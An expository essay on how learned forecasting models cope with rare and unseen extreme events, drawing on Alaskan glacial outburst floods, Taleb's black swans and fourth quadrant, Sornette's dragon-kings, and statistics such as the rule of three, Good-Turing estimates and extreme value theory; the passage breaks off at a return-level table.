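# How learned forecasting models handle rare events outside their training data

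## Rare events and what a learned model has seen

A learned forecasting model is a computer program that predicts an outcome using a rule it has learned from past examples. The rule starts as a general formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the program computes a prediction for each past case, compares it with what happened, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through the data, the weights stay fixed, and forecasters apply the formula to new cases. The training data contain many examples of common events, few of rare ones, and none of some possible ones, but the people who rely on the forecasts often care most about the rare events.

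*Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case, Google's global flood model. The model learns to predict a river's average daily flow from weather, such as rain and temperature, and from 92 fixed attributes of the land that drains into the river, such as slope, soil and forest cover. River gauge records from 1980 to 2024 provide the correct flows for training.

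The training distribution is the range and frequency of cases in the records a model learns from. For example, a chart of how often each level of river flow occurs would have a hump at ordinary flows and a long, thin tail at the high end. A tail is fat if a few extreme outcomes dominate the totals and averages. A case is out of distribution if it is unlike anything in the training data, in size or in kind.

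### Three kinds of rare flood

The US Geological Survey has measured the flow of the Mendenhall River, near Juneau, Alaska, since 1965, and its record includes three different kinds of rare flood. *Juneau/Mendenhall River Flooding* (Jacobs, Ostman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the highest flow before July 2011 was 16,000 cubic feet per second, during a rainstorm in September 1995. Suppose an engineer had trained a model on that record in June 2011.

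A model can still get the 1995 flood wrong, even though that rare flood is in its training data. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the type of neural network that Google's flood model also uses, on 196 Swiss river catchments. They measured flow as a depth of water spread over the whole catchment. The largest flood in the training data was 183 mm in a day, yet the trained network cannot output more than 73 mm, whatever the rainfall, and in practice it never exceeded 60 mm. The network's last step is a weighted sum of 64 internal signals, each of limited size, so the weights set a maximum output.

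Only 66 days in the training data exceeded 73 mm, about 0.01% of the total, and training went through each of them twenty times. Baste and colleagues offer several explanations without choosing between them. Fitting those few days might have reduced accuracy on the many common ones, the error measure used in training may favour underestimates of rare peaks, and the measurements are noisy. The same network scored 0.84 on a standard measure of overall skill, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the river's mean flow.

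A flood can also be larger than any in the training data. Suicide Basin, above the Mendenhall River, is a side valley that a retreating glacier left empty. Meltwater and rain fill it each year behind a dam of ice, until the water lifts the ice and drains out underneath. The largest outburst flood that Jacobs and colleagues list through 2022 peaked at 20,000 cubic feet per second. In August 2023 the basin drained completely for the first time, and the river reached 34,200. It reached 42,700 in 2024 and, according to provisional figures, 51,000 in 2025. A model trained on data through 2022 would have had outburst floods in its data, but none nearly as large as these.

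Baste and colleagues tested this by feeding their network artificial storms of the sizes that engineers design for. They looked at the one-day storm that produced the most runoff in each of 25 catchments. Going from a storm expected once in 50 years to one expected once in 300 years raised the rainfall by 43%, but the network's predicted flow rose by only 25%. Real catchments usually shed a larger share of the rain as the ground fills up, whereas the network predicted a smaller share. A hybrid, in which a neural network sets the parameters of a conventional water-balance model, predicted a 48% increase in flow. A larger network with American rivers added to its training data could reach 110 mm, though that data included a flood of 299 mm.

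Record floods can still be forecast in principle. On August 12, 2025, the US National Weather Service forecast that the Mendenhall would crest between 16.25 and 16.75 feet, above every earlier crest. It crested the next morning at 16.65 feet. The forecasters had scaled up earlier outbursts by the volume of water in the basin, and that relationship held outside the range of the record. Heavy rain hid the start of the drainage, so their first forecast put the crest hours too late. The forecast height was less accurate the next year, when the river crested at 14.7 feet, well below initial predictions (Soliman, Larson and Smith, 2026, *‘A big sense of relief’*).

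Finally, a flood can be of a kind that the data never contained. The model of June 2011 would have faced one a month later, when Suicide Basin first drained on July 19–21, 2011. The gauge had recorded no outburst flood in the previous 46 years or so. *Juneau Mendenhall River Flooding* (2026), a summary from ACCAP, an Alaskan climate research centre, reports that the water flooded the View Drive area after its residents had evacuated, and that the city cut the power. A flood of a new kind can be smaller than earlier floods. The outburst of August 2020 peaked at 15,200 cubic feet per second, less than the 1995 rain flood. The cause of the outburst floods was missing from the older data, and a model that takes in rainfall and temperature has no input that represents it.

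A much worse example occurred in Nepal on August 26, 2026, when part of a glacier collapsed high in the Himalayas in clear weather and sent ice, rock and water roughly 100 kilometres down the valleys. Axios' *Why Nepal's rare, deadly flood struck without warning* (2026) gives early counts of nearly 700 dead and nearly 3,000 missing. Nepal's warning system monitors rainfall and rivers, but no rain fell and no river rose beforehand.

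A larger flood can be hard to distinguish from a new kind of flood. Jacobs and colleagues suspect that the complete drainings since 2023 are a new regime. If so, the record flows on the Mendenhall are partly larger floods and partly a new kind.

### Black swans and gray swans

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, gave the best-known name, "black swan", to an event that the past gave no hint of. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan*, he gives such an event three attributes. It is an outlier, because "nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility", it has an extreme impact, and people later construct explanations that make it look predictable.

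The name "black swan" comes from an old puzzle about induction. Europeans had seen only white swans until they reached Australia, where a single black one disproved the rule that all swans are white. Taleb distinguishes the philosophical question of whether an exception is possible from his own, which is how much of history and of people's fortunes a few extreme events account for. The Mendenhall flood of 2011 was an outlier in the gauge record, but it was not a black swan by this definition because the damage was local.

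Taleb also says that a black swan depends on the observer. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators, and Taleb calls the search for an "objective" black swan the most severe mistake that readers make. This matters for learned models because a model and its users have different information. The Nepal flood fell outside everything that the warning system measured. Geologists could not have predicted the day, but they already knew that glaciers can release floods and debris flows in fair weather, as happened at Mount Rainier in 2001.

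A gray swan is an event that people know to be possible but that is missing from the record or from a model's training data. In the *Glossary* of *The Black Swan*, Taleb uses the term for events that people can partly take into account but cannot calculate precisely, including earthquakes and stock market crashes, which have happened many times. Weather researchers use the term more narrowly. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) define gray swans as "plausible but unobserved extreme events". They created one by making small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona (2022) in a weather model. The resulting storm followed the track of Hurricane Sandy (2012) but was stronger, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower.

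For a learned model, the record that matters is its training set. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) count a storm as a gray swan if it is rarer and stronger than any in the training data. Under this definition, deleting training data can make a storm a gray swan, and adding data from elsewhere can stop it from being one. In a later article for a wider audience, they mention weather models that forecast a kind of extreme rain unknown in one region because it is common in another. Whether the Mendenhall flood of 2011 would have been new to a model therefore depends on whether its training data included other rivers with lakes dammed by ice.

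### Forecasts and how to score them

A point forecast gives a single value, such as a flow of 8,500 cubic feet per second tomorrow. A probabilistic forecast gives probabilities for the possible outcomes. The difference is large for rare, extreme outcomes. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the river will run at 5,000 and a 10% chance that an ice dam will fail and raise the flow to 40,000. The mean is 8,500, which occurs in neither scenario and would not alarm anyone. Google's flood model predicts a full distribution for each day, and Cohen and colleagues take its mean as the point forecast they evaluate.

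Weather forecasters often produce probabilities with an ensemble, a set of forecasts of the same event whose spread expresses the uncertainty. Usually they run one model many times from slightly different estimates of the current weather. If 10 of 50 runs produce a flood, the forecast probability is 20%. The spread reflects only uncertainty about what differs between the runs. If the model's training data has a gap, all 50 runs are affected by it, and they can agree closely and all be wrong.

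A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, floods should occur on about one in ten of the days it gives a 10% chance of flooding. Checking calibration takes many cases when the probabilities are small. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 independent events a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none of them will happen. If the true probability of each is 3%, that chance is still 5%. So 100 such forecasts with no events are only weak evidence against a threefold understatement of the risk.

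The Brier score for a single forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a flood a 10% chance scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if the river stays within its banks and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it floods. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the true probability. If the true probability is q, stating p instead raises the expected score by (p − q)².

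That penalty becomes tiny for rare events. If a flood has a true chance of 1%, a forecaster who says 1% will average a score of 0.0099, and one who says the flood is impossible will average 0.0100. The first forecaster scores better, but the difference is so small that it could take an enormous number of forecasts to detect. Grading only the days on which a flood occurred is worse, because a forecaster who predicts a flood every day then gets the best score.

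For a quantity such as river flow, forecasters use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the Brier score integrated over every possible threshold:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − O(x))² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the flow will be at most x, and O(x) is 0 when x is below the observed flow and 1 otherwise. Suppose a forecast puts half its probability on 10,000 cubic feet per second and half on 20,000, and the river reaches 20,000. F and O differ only between those values, by 0.5, so the score is 0.5² × 10,000 = 2,500 cubic feet per second. For a point forecast, the CRPS is the absolute error, so a single prediction of 15,000 would have scored 5,000.

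Averages of any such score can hide what happens in the tail. Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues (2026), in *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation...*, compared a learned model that contains physical equations with a purely data-driven LSTM on American rivers. Overall skill was almost the same, at 0.710 against 0.726 on the scale where 1 is perfect. For floods of a size expected less than once a century, the LSTM's typical error in the height of the peak was 59%, and the model with physics cut that by about a third. (The two models used different rainfall data, so some of the gap may come from there.)

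A global average can also understate a learned model's advantage in extreme weather. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) examined 178 tropical cyclones and found that two operational AI ensembles outperformed the leading European physics-based ensemble in CRPS by a larger relative margin near the cyclones than across the globe.

### Evidence about events that almost never happen

Theory can sometimes establish a model's limits before a flood tests them. The Swiss network's 73 mm ceiling, for example, follows from its weights alone. Theory is much weaker at estimating how likely an unobserved event is. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that extrapolates beyond the largest observation, depends on the assumption that the process behind past extremes will also produce future ones. Applied to the Mendenhall gauge in 2010, it would have described only larger rain floods. Taleb also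 points out that the problem is circular, because we need data to identify a probability distribution and need to know the distribution to tell how much data is enough.

Researchers can create the missing test cases by removing the largest events from the training data and then testing the model on them. Any difference in the forecasts then has a known cause, but the results depend a good deal on the set-up. According to Baste and colleagues, Frame and colleagues ran a test in 2022 that withheld the highest flows on American rivers. On the most extreme events, the LSTM did better than one of two conventional models and slightly worse than the other. Baste and colleagues' own results were less favorable to the LSTM, but they changed the rainfall without changing temperature or sunshine, and nobody has ever measured the flow that such storms would cause. Sun and colleagues studied only one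 weather model and one type of extreme, because training is expensive. Experimenters can also hide only events that somebody has already thought of, so these experiments are informative about gray swans but reveal almost nothing about black swans.

The operational record consists of forecasts that a working system issued before the outcome, and it includes problems that experiments leave out. At Juneau in 2025, these included satellite outages at the basin gauge and the rain that hid the onset. The operational record is the only one of these sources that can contain a real surprise, but the sample is very small. Suicide Basin drained completely only four times between August 2023 and August 2025, so one good or bad forecast would change the assessment of the models. Both the models and the glacier also change between events.

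Forecasting tournaments, in which many people or programs assign probabilities to the same questions, get around the shortage by pooling hundreds of unrelated questions. They can show who is well calibrated at 20% or 70%, and whether that skill lasts from one year to the next. But somebody has to write each question, so events that nobody imagined never appear, and organizers need answers within months or a few years. Small probabilities also remain hard to check, because 200 questions about separate 1% risks would produce only two events on average.

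## When a rare exception makes a forecasting rule inadequate

One black swan refutes the statement "all swans are white" but not "99.9% of swans are white", which leads us to expect about one swan of another colour in every thousand. Exceptions count against the second statement only if they are too frequent. Five black swans in a random sample of a thousand would be strong evidence against it, because if the true rate were one in a thousand, only about 0.4% of such samples would contain five or more.

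Most learned forecasting models resemble the statement about 99.9% of swans. Their developers report an average error or a probability, and one bad miss does not disprove either. But a model can also imply an "all swans" claim that nobody intended. The Swiss river model, for example, cannot predict more than 73 mm, which rules out larger floods even though its training data contained some. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of exactly zero makes the same kind of claim.

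In a footnote to *On the Plumage of Birds*, Taleb sets this logical problem aside to focus on "the oversize role of extreme events in many domains in life". He adds that such events make the world less predictable, and that people need to be robust to the harmful ones and exposed to the beneficial ones. Whether a forecasting rule is adequate therefore depends on what an exception would do to the people who rely on it, as well as on whether one could happen.

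### What an exception costs

Suppose a trader follows a rule that is right on 999 days out of 1,000. Each right day earns 1 and the wrong day costs L, so the average profit per day is

0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × L

Suppose a trader's forecasts are right on 99.9% of days, and the trader gains 1 on each of those days and loses L on each of the others. On average, the trader breaks even when L = 999. If a bad day costs 100, the trader makes about 0.90 a day. If it costs 10,000, the trader loses about 9 a day, even though the forecasts are just as accurate. In general, when exceptions have probability p, the trader breaks even at a loss of (1 − p)/p times the daily gain. Taleb (2008) similarly argues in *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant* that when forecasts are right 99% of the time, the remaining 1% can outweigh everything else.

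The trader also needs to know how often exceptions happen. If a bad day costs 500, the rule earns about 0.50 a day with one exception per 1,000 days, but loses about 0.25 a day with one per 400. A record of 1,000 days without an exception would not settle which rate is correct, since it has a 37% chance of occurring at the lower rate and still an 8% chance at the higher one. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008), an essay for general readers, illustrates this with a turkey that a farmer feeds for 1,000 days. Each day adds to the statistical evidence that humans care about turkeys, but on day 1,001 the turkey is killed.

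A rule that is profitable on average can also bankrupt a trader before the long-run profits arrive. A trader who starts with 200 and faces a loss of 500 cannot pay if the exception comes within the first 300 days. At one exception per 1,000 days, the chance of that is 26%. Trading with borrowed money makes this worse because it multiplies the losses without adding to the capital that absorbs them.

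The same forecast can be adequate for one user and inadequate for another. Taleb compares wine ratings, where an error hardly matters to the buyer, with credit ratings, where errors bankrupted banks. A river model that underestimates only the largest floods might be good enough for planning next week's hydroelectric output but dangerous for deciding whom to evacuate.

### Taleb's four quadrants

Taleb turns this into a map of where statistical forecasts are safe. One axis is the payoff, meaning what the outcome is worth to the person making the decision. A simple payoff depends only on whether something happens, as in a bet on an election. A complex payoff depends on how large the outcome is, as with most investments and most disasters. He writes the expected payoff as

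∫ f(x) p(x) dx

where p(x) is the probability density of outcome x and f(x) is its payoff. For a simple payoff, f is constant over the outcomes that count as the event, so the integral is just the event's probability times a fixed amount. For a complex payoff, f grows with x. The largest payoffs then multiply the smallest probabilities, which are the ones that forecasters know least about.

The other axis is the tail. If we add the heaviest person on the planet to a sample of 1,000 people, the total weight barely changes. If we add Bill Gates, the total wealth changes enormously. Taleb's main mathematical model of a fat tail is a power law, in which the probability of exceeding a large value x is

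P(X > x) = K x^(−α)

The tail exponent α measures how fast the tail thins, and a lower α means a fatter tail. When α is 2, doubling the threshold divides the probability of exceeding it by four, however far out we start. For a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, going from 2 to 4 standard deviations divides the probability by about 700, and going from 4 to 8 divides it by about 50 billion.

Fat-tailed extremes have no typical size, whereas a Gaussian quantity that exceeds 6 standard deviations usually does so by very little. Taleb examined extreme moves in 43 market prices and interest rates, measuring them in units of the mean deviation (the average distance from the mean). Upward moves of more than 10 units averaged about 14, and those of more than 20 averaged about 36, though only six exceeded 20.

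| | Simple payoff | Complex payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Thin tails** | First quadrant: forecasts are safe (casino bets, some medical decisions) | Second quadrant: statistical methods mostly work |
| **Fat or unknown tails** | Third quadrant: errors do little harm (a bet on whether a market will fall) | Fourth quadrant: forecasts are dangerous (epidemics, natural catastrophes, investments with borrowed money) |

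(Taleb's essay numbers the second and third quadrants the other way round.)

Taleb advises people not to forecast remote payoffs in the fourth quadrant, and says that having no model is better than having just any model. He recommends changing the payoff instead. An investor can buy insurance against losses beyond some limit, or keep most of their money in Treasury bills and put a small part in very risky assets, so that they can lose only the small part. Taleb also recommends spare capacity, such as idle cash, which he compares to having two kidneys. He distrusts stress tests, in which a bank checks whether it would survive an assumed crisis, because no crisis size is typical. The danger comes only from harmful surprises, so a biotech company, whose surprises are mostly good, has less reason to avoid this quadrant.

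Capping the loss at 400 would make the trader's 99.9% rule profitable at any exception rate below about one in 400, and the trader would not have to estimate how bad the worst day could be. This seems clearly advisable when a cap is cheap.

Taleb dismisses the risk in the third quadrant too quickly, though. The trader who always loses exactly 500 on a bad day has a simple payoff, but still goes from profit to loss if the true rate of bad days is one in 400 rather than one in 1,000. Capping a loss removes uncertainty about its size but not about its frequency. It also moves the loss to somebody else. Taleb concedes in a footnote that an insurer with many capped claims may face a total almost as bad as an uncapped one.

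The advice to leave the fourth quadrant works best for people who can choose their exposure, as investors do. A town that already stands beside a river can't avoid its exposure to floods. It has to choose a height for its levee, and any height implies a guess about how likely extreme floods are. If the engineers refuse to use a model, they still make that guess, but they don't write it down.

### How much a single day can weigh

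Taleb's main evidence that standard statistics fail in the fourth quadrant comes from the same 43 series, which he believes cover about 98% of what people trade. For each series, he computed the fourth moment, the average of the fourth powers of the daily returns, and the share of it that came from the largest day. That share was 0.79 for the S&P 500 over 56 years and 0.94 for silver over 46 years. He would expect about 0.006 with 10,000 Gaussian observations.

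Suppose a price moves by 1% on 9,999 days and by 20% on one day. The fourth powers of these moves add up to 9,999 for the ordinary days and 160,000 for the large one, which is 94% of the total. The large day makes up only about 4% of the sum of squares, but that is still as much as 400 ordinary days. This matters for learned models because developers often train them to minimize squared errors.

Kurtosis, the usual measure of how fat a tail is, is the fourth moment divided by the square of the variance (for returns that average about zero). It equals 3 for a Gaussian. Taleb's figures were 38 for the S&P 500 and 160 for silver. If a year has 250 trading days, his table implies that leaving out the largest day would reduce these to about 9 and about 12. Silver's published kurtosis therefore comes mostly from one day. Gold has a kurtosis of 11.9, and its largest day contributed only 0.04 of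 its fourth moment. Without its largest day, silver would have had about the same kurtosis as gold, so gold's record is little assurance that it won't have a similar day.

The effect on variance is less direct. By the same calculation, the largest day contributed only about 5% of the S&P 500's variance and 11% of silver's. But the fourth moment determines how far we can trust an estimate of variance. With n independent observations and kurtosis κ, the relative standard error of the estimate is roughly

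√((κ − 1)/n)

With 10,000 observations, the standard error of the estimated variance is 1.4% of the variance if the kurtosis, κ, is 3, and 6.1% if κ is 38. If one day's data can move the estimate of κ from 9 to 38, the standard error is also very uncertain.

The formula breaks down if the tail exponent is 4 or less, because the true fourth moment is then infinite and any value computed from a sample reflects only which observations happened to be drawn. *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (Sornette, 2009) gives an exponent of about 3 for daily returns on the Dow Jones index. At that value the variance is finite, but the error in estimating it shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of observations instead of the square root, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data instead of four times as much. At an exponent of 2 or below, the variance is not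 finite. Taleb found that estimates of the exponent from different samples had an average error of more than 1, so we often cannot tell from the data which case applies.

Taleb concludes that "no sample will ever deliver the true variance in reasonable time", and that methods that rely on variance, including ordinary regression, are therefore useless in the fourth quadrant. His data don't support a claim this strong. If the tail exponent is near 3, the estimates converge, but slowly. The share of kurtosis that comes from a single day also varies a lot between series. The median share across the 43 series was 0.12, and only seven exceeded one half. Wheat's share was 0.02, though even that is more than three times the Gaussian figure. Taleb's essay lists sugar and the dollar–yen rate among the series in which one day supplies 70–90% of the kurtosis, but the table in his paper gives 0.30 and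 0.27.

In another test, he added up each series' deviations beyond 7% in one year and compared the total with the next year's. Past extremes did not appear to predict later ones, although the average size of ordinary moves in one period did predict the average size in the next. A model trained on past prices alone could therefore forecast everyday volatility well without learning anything useful about the extremes.

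### Exceptions with a mechanism of their own

Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies financial crashes, thinks that many extremes are more learnable than this. He argues that an extra mechanism amplifies them, so they don't follow the same distribution as ordinary events. He calls them "dragon-kings", after a king whose fortune can far exceed what the distribution of his subjects' wealth would suggest, and a dragon because it is a different kind of animal. *Prediction* (2010) presents the idea as a direct refutation of the claim that black swans dominate most systems. If the exceptions to a rule share a mechanism, a forecaster can learn a second rule for them.

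Any forecasting rule based on rainfall fails for the Mendenhall River's outburst floods, but a rule based on the volume of water in Suicide Basin works. Forecasters could use that rule in 2025 because they knew what caused the floods, had a decade of smaller outbursts to scale up from, and could measure the water in the basin. They had none of this information in July 2011.

Sornette's main example is the stock market. The Nasdaq index falls by 10% in a day about once in four years, so the probability on any one day is about 1 in 1,000. If daily losses were independent, the probability of three such days in a row would be one in a billion, or about once in 4 million years. Markets around the world have had many crashes of that size within decades. Sornette argues that losses become dependent during a crash, as investors imitate each other and selling leads to more selling. He and Anders Johansen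 therefore studied drawdowns, which are whole runs of losses, instead of single days. One distribution fitted about 99% of the drawdowns. The two rejected, at the 99.9% confidence level, the hypothesis that the rest came from the same distribution.

Experiments on rats provide better evidence of a separate mechanism, because the researchers could trigger it with a drug. Sornette describes how Osorio and colleagues gave rats a drug that strengthens the excitatory coupling between neurons and causes seizures. In nine rats on low doses, the seizure energies followed a power law. In 19 rats on the highest tolerable doses, there were also more very large seizures than the power law would give.

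The review *Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012) describes a storm on the Venezuelan coast in December 1999 that brought 120, 410 and 290 mm of rain to one station on successive days. Until then, the station's wettest day since 1961 had brought 140 mm. Süveges and Davison analysed the record and found that standard extreme-value models could not account for the storm, but a model combining three types of rain event could. It classified the storm as a type that lasts for days and has a heavy-tailed rainfall distribution. Most other large rainfalls there came from short local storms.

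But it is easy to mistake ordinary extremes for dragon-kings. In a sample from a power law, the chance that the largest event is more than r times the second largest is r^(−α). For earthquake energies, with an exponent of about 2/3, there is a 22% chance that the largest earthquake released more than ten times the energy of the second largest, even with no special mechanism. The choice of baseline also matters. Janczura and Weron found no outliers among the Nasdaq drawdowns when they fitted a curve to just the upper tail, but when they fitted it to all the drawdowns, most of the largest 10% were outliers. Sornette and Ouillon reply that this still shows two regimes. That may be right, but a regime that includes a tenth of all drawdowns is too common to be much of a warning sign for a crash.

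A mistaken second rule can also do harm. Some seismologists held that each fault segment produces "characteristic" large earthquakes of similar size. According to Sornette and Ouillon, hazard maps based on this idea essentially ruled out a magnitude 9 earthquake off Tohoku, Japan, but one struck in March 2011. Sornette and Ouillon found no irrefutable evidence of dragon-kings among earthquakes and considered the question open for floods. *Haicheng and Tangshan Earthquakes as potential Dragon-Kings* (2025) revives the idea in another form. It proposes that dragon-king earthquakes can span several faults and come from unique physical feedbacks, whereas characteristic earthquakes recur on the same segment.

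Events that arise from "unique" circumstances are hard to train a model on, because the more special the circumstances, the fewer examples there are. Engineers who test rocket pressure tanks can get more examples by breaking more tanks, but nobody can repeatedly test economies to failure. Sornette reports that the European aerospace industry routinely predicts the failure of such tanks from the accelerating crackle of small fractures. The idea also covers only some exceptions, since *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (2024) reserves the term for events that build up inside a system, in contrast to outliers, which often come from outside.

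Sornette has nevertheless tried to forecast markets this way. His group fits a curve to prices that rise faster than exponentially, with oscillations that speed up towards a critical date, when the bubble should end. In September 2007 the method predicted that a bubble in Chinese shares listed in Hong Kong would end in early 2008. Sornette announced this in October, and the index fell by 20% about a month later. He counts this as a success, although the fall began before the predicted date. In *Mastering Uncertainty*, Sornette (2025) also cites warnings before the American house-price peak of 2006 and major falls in Chinese shares, but he gives no count of false alarms, so it is hard to say how much skill the method has.

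### Whether fat tails make events unpredictable

The usual argument that fat tails make extreme events unpredictable has a gap, even when the largest events fit the same power law as smaller ones. According to this argument, one power law fits both small and great earthquakes, so the same process produces both. A great earthquake is then a small one that did not stop, and nothing distinguishes it beforehand. Sornette attributes this reasoning to the physicist Per Bak and to Taleb, and replies that the largest events often do not fit the power law.

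A distribution of event sizes pools many different situations, but a forecaster can look at today's situation. For example, a river's daily departures from its mean flow might be Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 on 99% of days and 10 on the 1% of days when a lake behind an ice dam is draining. The pooled record then has a fat tail, with a kurtosis of about 77. A forecaster who has only the river gauge faces that fat tail, while one who can watch the lake knows which standard deviation applies that day and faces an ordinary Gaussian.

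Taleb could fairly object that this mixture is not a true power law, and he agrees that these milder tails are manageable when the jumps are known. But earthquake energies do follow a power law over a wide range, and seismologists can still forecast that a large earthquake will raise the rate of further ones for a while. Conversely, total winnings from many small roulette bets have a thin tail, yet nobody can predict the next spin.

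"Unpredictable" can also mean several things. Sornette and Ouillon use "forecast" for the probability of an event within some period and "prediction" for its size, place and time. If events occur at random at a constant rate, nobody can predict the next one, but good forecasts of the rate are possible. Such a forecast may be enough for setting building standards, but it doesn't help someone decide when to order an evacuation.

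How well a learned model handles a rare exception depends largely on whether its inputs include the thing that changes. In *Toward a Geopolitical Crisis Observatory*, Sornette (2026) argues that extending past trends is not enough and that forecasters should try to detect a change in the mechanism itself. He and Ouillon list possible signs, such as slower recovery from small disturbances and growing fluctuations. These can show that a system is becoming unstable, but not when the change will happen.

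Fat tails do more damage to forecasts of size. Under a power law with an exponent above 1, the average loss among those that exceed a threshold K is αK/(α − 1). That is 1.5K when α is 3, 2K when α is 2, and 3K when α is 1.5. The probability of exceeding a distant threshold changes far more. At 100 times the level where the power law starts, it is one in a million when α is 3 and one in 10,000 when α is 2. Taleb's example is the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which predicted a credit crisis before the bank losses of 2007–09 and still suffered badly because it did not foresee the extent. (Whether skill at yes-or-no questions carries over to such cases is the subject of his dispute with Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who runs forecasting tournaments.)

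Forecasters can estimate the size of a flood from the volume of water in Suicide Basin, but markets seem to have no comparable measure. Sornette says his method can predict the end of a bubble but not a crash, since a bubble can also end in a plateau or a slow decline. So an investor who trusts one of his warnings still has good reason to take Taleb's advice and cap the possible loss.

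## Statistical theory for events seldom or never observed

By June 2011, the gauge on the Mendenhall River had run for about 46 years without recording an outburst flood. A record without an event limits how likely the event could have been, but it can't show that the event is impossible.

Assume that the flood has the same probability p every year and that the years are independent. The chance of n years without a flood is then (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the more surprising a long quiet run would be, and statisticians usually draw the line where the chance of such a run falls to 5%:

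(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on its probability. For a 99% bound, the 3 becomes 4.6. The Mendenhall record gives 3/46, or about 6.5% a year, so 46 years without a flood could not rule out a flood every 15 years or so.

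The bound also assumes that p stays the same. On the Mendenhall it didn't, because the glacier was retreating.

Showing that an event is very improbable takes a very long record. To show that an event has less than a one-in-a-million chance per day, an engineer would need 3 million days without one, or about 8,200 years. Comparing two small probabilities is even harder. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) further trained a language model to stop writing code with a certain security flaw. Typically, 2,000 samples from the model contained no flaw, either before or after this extra training. The rule of three gives the same upper bound of 0.15% for both, so the samples could not show whether the training had helped. Finding out by counting flaws took a few hundred thousand samples.

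The bound is higher if an event must occur more than once to be noticed. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, searched about 700,000 ChatGPT replies for new kinds of misbehavior. They assumed their search would find any kind that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed a 5% chance of missing any of up to ten new kinds. They could therefore rule out only new kinds with a rate above 0.00286%, or 20 in 700,000 instead of 3 in 700,000.

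A forecaster sometimes needs a single estimate instead of a bound. Zero is a bad choice because it would mean the event is impossible. Williams and colleagues use (k + ½)/(n + 1), where k is the number of events in n trials. For the Mendenhall in 2011, this gives about 1.1% a year.

### The probability of a new kind of event

The rule of three applies to an event that somebody has already named. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate the total probability of all kinds of event not yet observed, including those nobody has thought of. The Good–Turing estimate is N₁/n, where n is the number of observations and N₁ is the number of kinds observed exactly once.

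Suppose an engineer has sorted 200 floods on many rivers by cause. Rain caused 130, snowmelt 55 and ice jams 11. The other four each had a cause that appears only once: a glacial lake, a landslide dam, a broken levee and a tsunami. For exactly these four floods, the cause would be new to someone who had seen only the other 199. If the next flood comes from the same mixture of causes, the chance that its cause is new should therefore be about 4/200, or 2%.

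With a count as low as four, the true probability could plausibly be half or double the estimate. The estimate also depends on how finely the engineer sorts the floods. If she puts glacial lakes and landslide dams in one category, N₁ falls to two and the estimate to 1%. Records from a single gauge may also give no warning of a new kind of flood. If every kind of flood on the Mendenhall before 2011 had occurred several times, N₁ and the estimate would both have been zero.

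This partly answers Taleb's point about events outside all expectation, because a forecaster can estimate how often surprises will occur without imagining any of them. But the estimate does not indicate how large the next surprise will be, which mattered most in Taleb's fourth quadrant.

### Extrapolating beyond the largest observation

Extreme value theory deals with the size of rare events. For example, an engineer with 27 years of daily river levels might want to know what level the river exceeds once in 274 years, or 100,000 days. She first chooses a high threshold u, say a level of 3 in some convenient unit, which the river exceeds on only 1% of days. She records how far the river rose above u on each of those days and ignores the rest.

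She then fits the generalized Pareto distribution to these excesses. It gives the probability that a day already above u is above it by more than y:

P(X > u + y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excesses, and the shape ξ determines how quickly the tail thins out. Software usually finds the values of σ and ξ that make the observed excesses most probable.

When ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), so the probability falls by a factor of about 2.7 each time y increases by σ. When ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with exponent α = 1/ξ, so the exponent of about 3 that Sornette gives for the Dow Jones index corresponds to ξ of about 0.33. When ξ is negative, the formula gives zero probability to values above u − σ/ξ.

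The engineer can use this formula without knowing the distribution of ordinary river levels because of a theorem that Balkema and de Haan, and independently Pickands, proved in the 1970s. For nearly all the distributions that statisticians use, the distribution of excesses over a threshold approaches a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises.

To get the probability of exceeding a distant level x, she multiplies the share of days above the threshold, ζ, by the fitted tail. Setting the result equal to 1/N and solving for x gives the return level, the level that the river exceeds on average once in N days:

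x = u + (σ/ξ) × [(Nζ)^ξ − 1]

When ξ is 0, the return level is u + σ ln(Nζ). With ζ = 0.01 and N = 100,000, the river is above the threshold on about 1,000 days and exceeds the return level on one of them. For u = 3, σ = 1 and ξ = 0.2, the return level is 3 + 5 × (1,000^0.2 − 1), or about 17.9.

| Level exceeded once in | ξ = −0.2 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.2 | ξ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 days | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
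| 10,000 days | 6.0 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 16.3 |
| 100,000 days | 6.7 | 9.9 | 17.9 | 40.1 |

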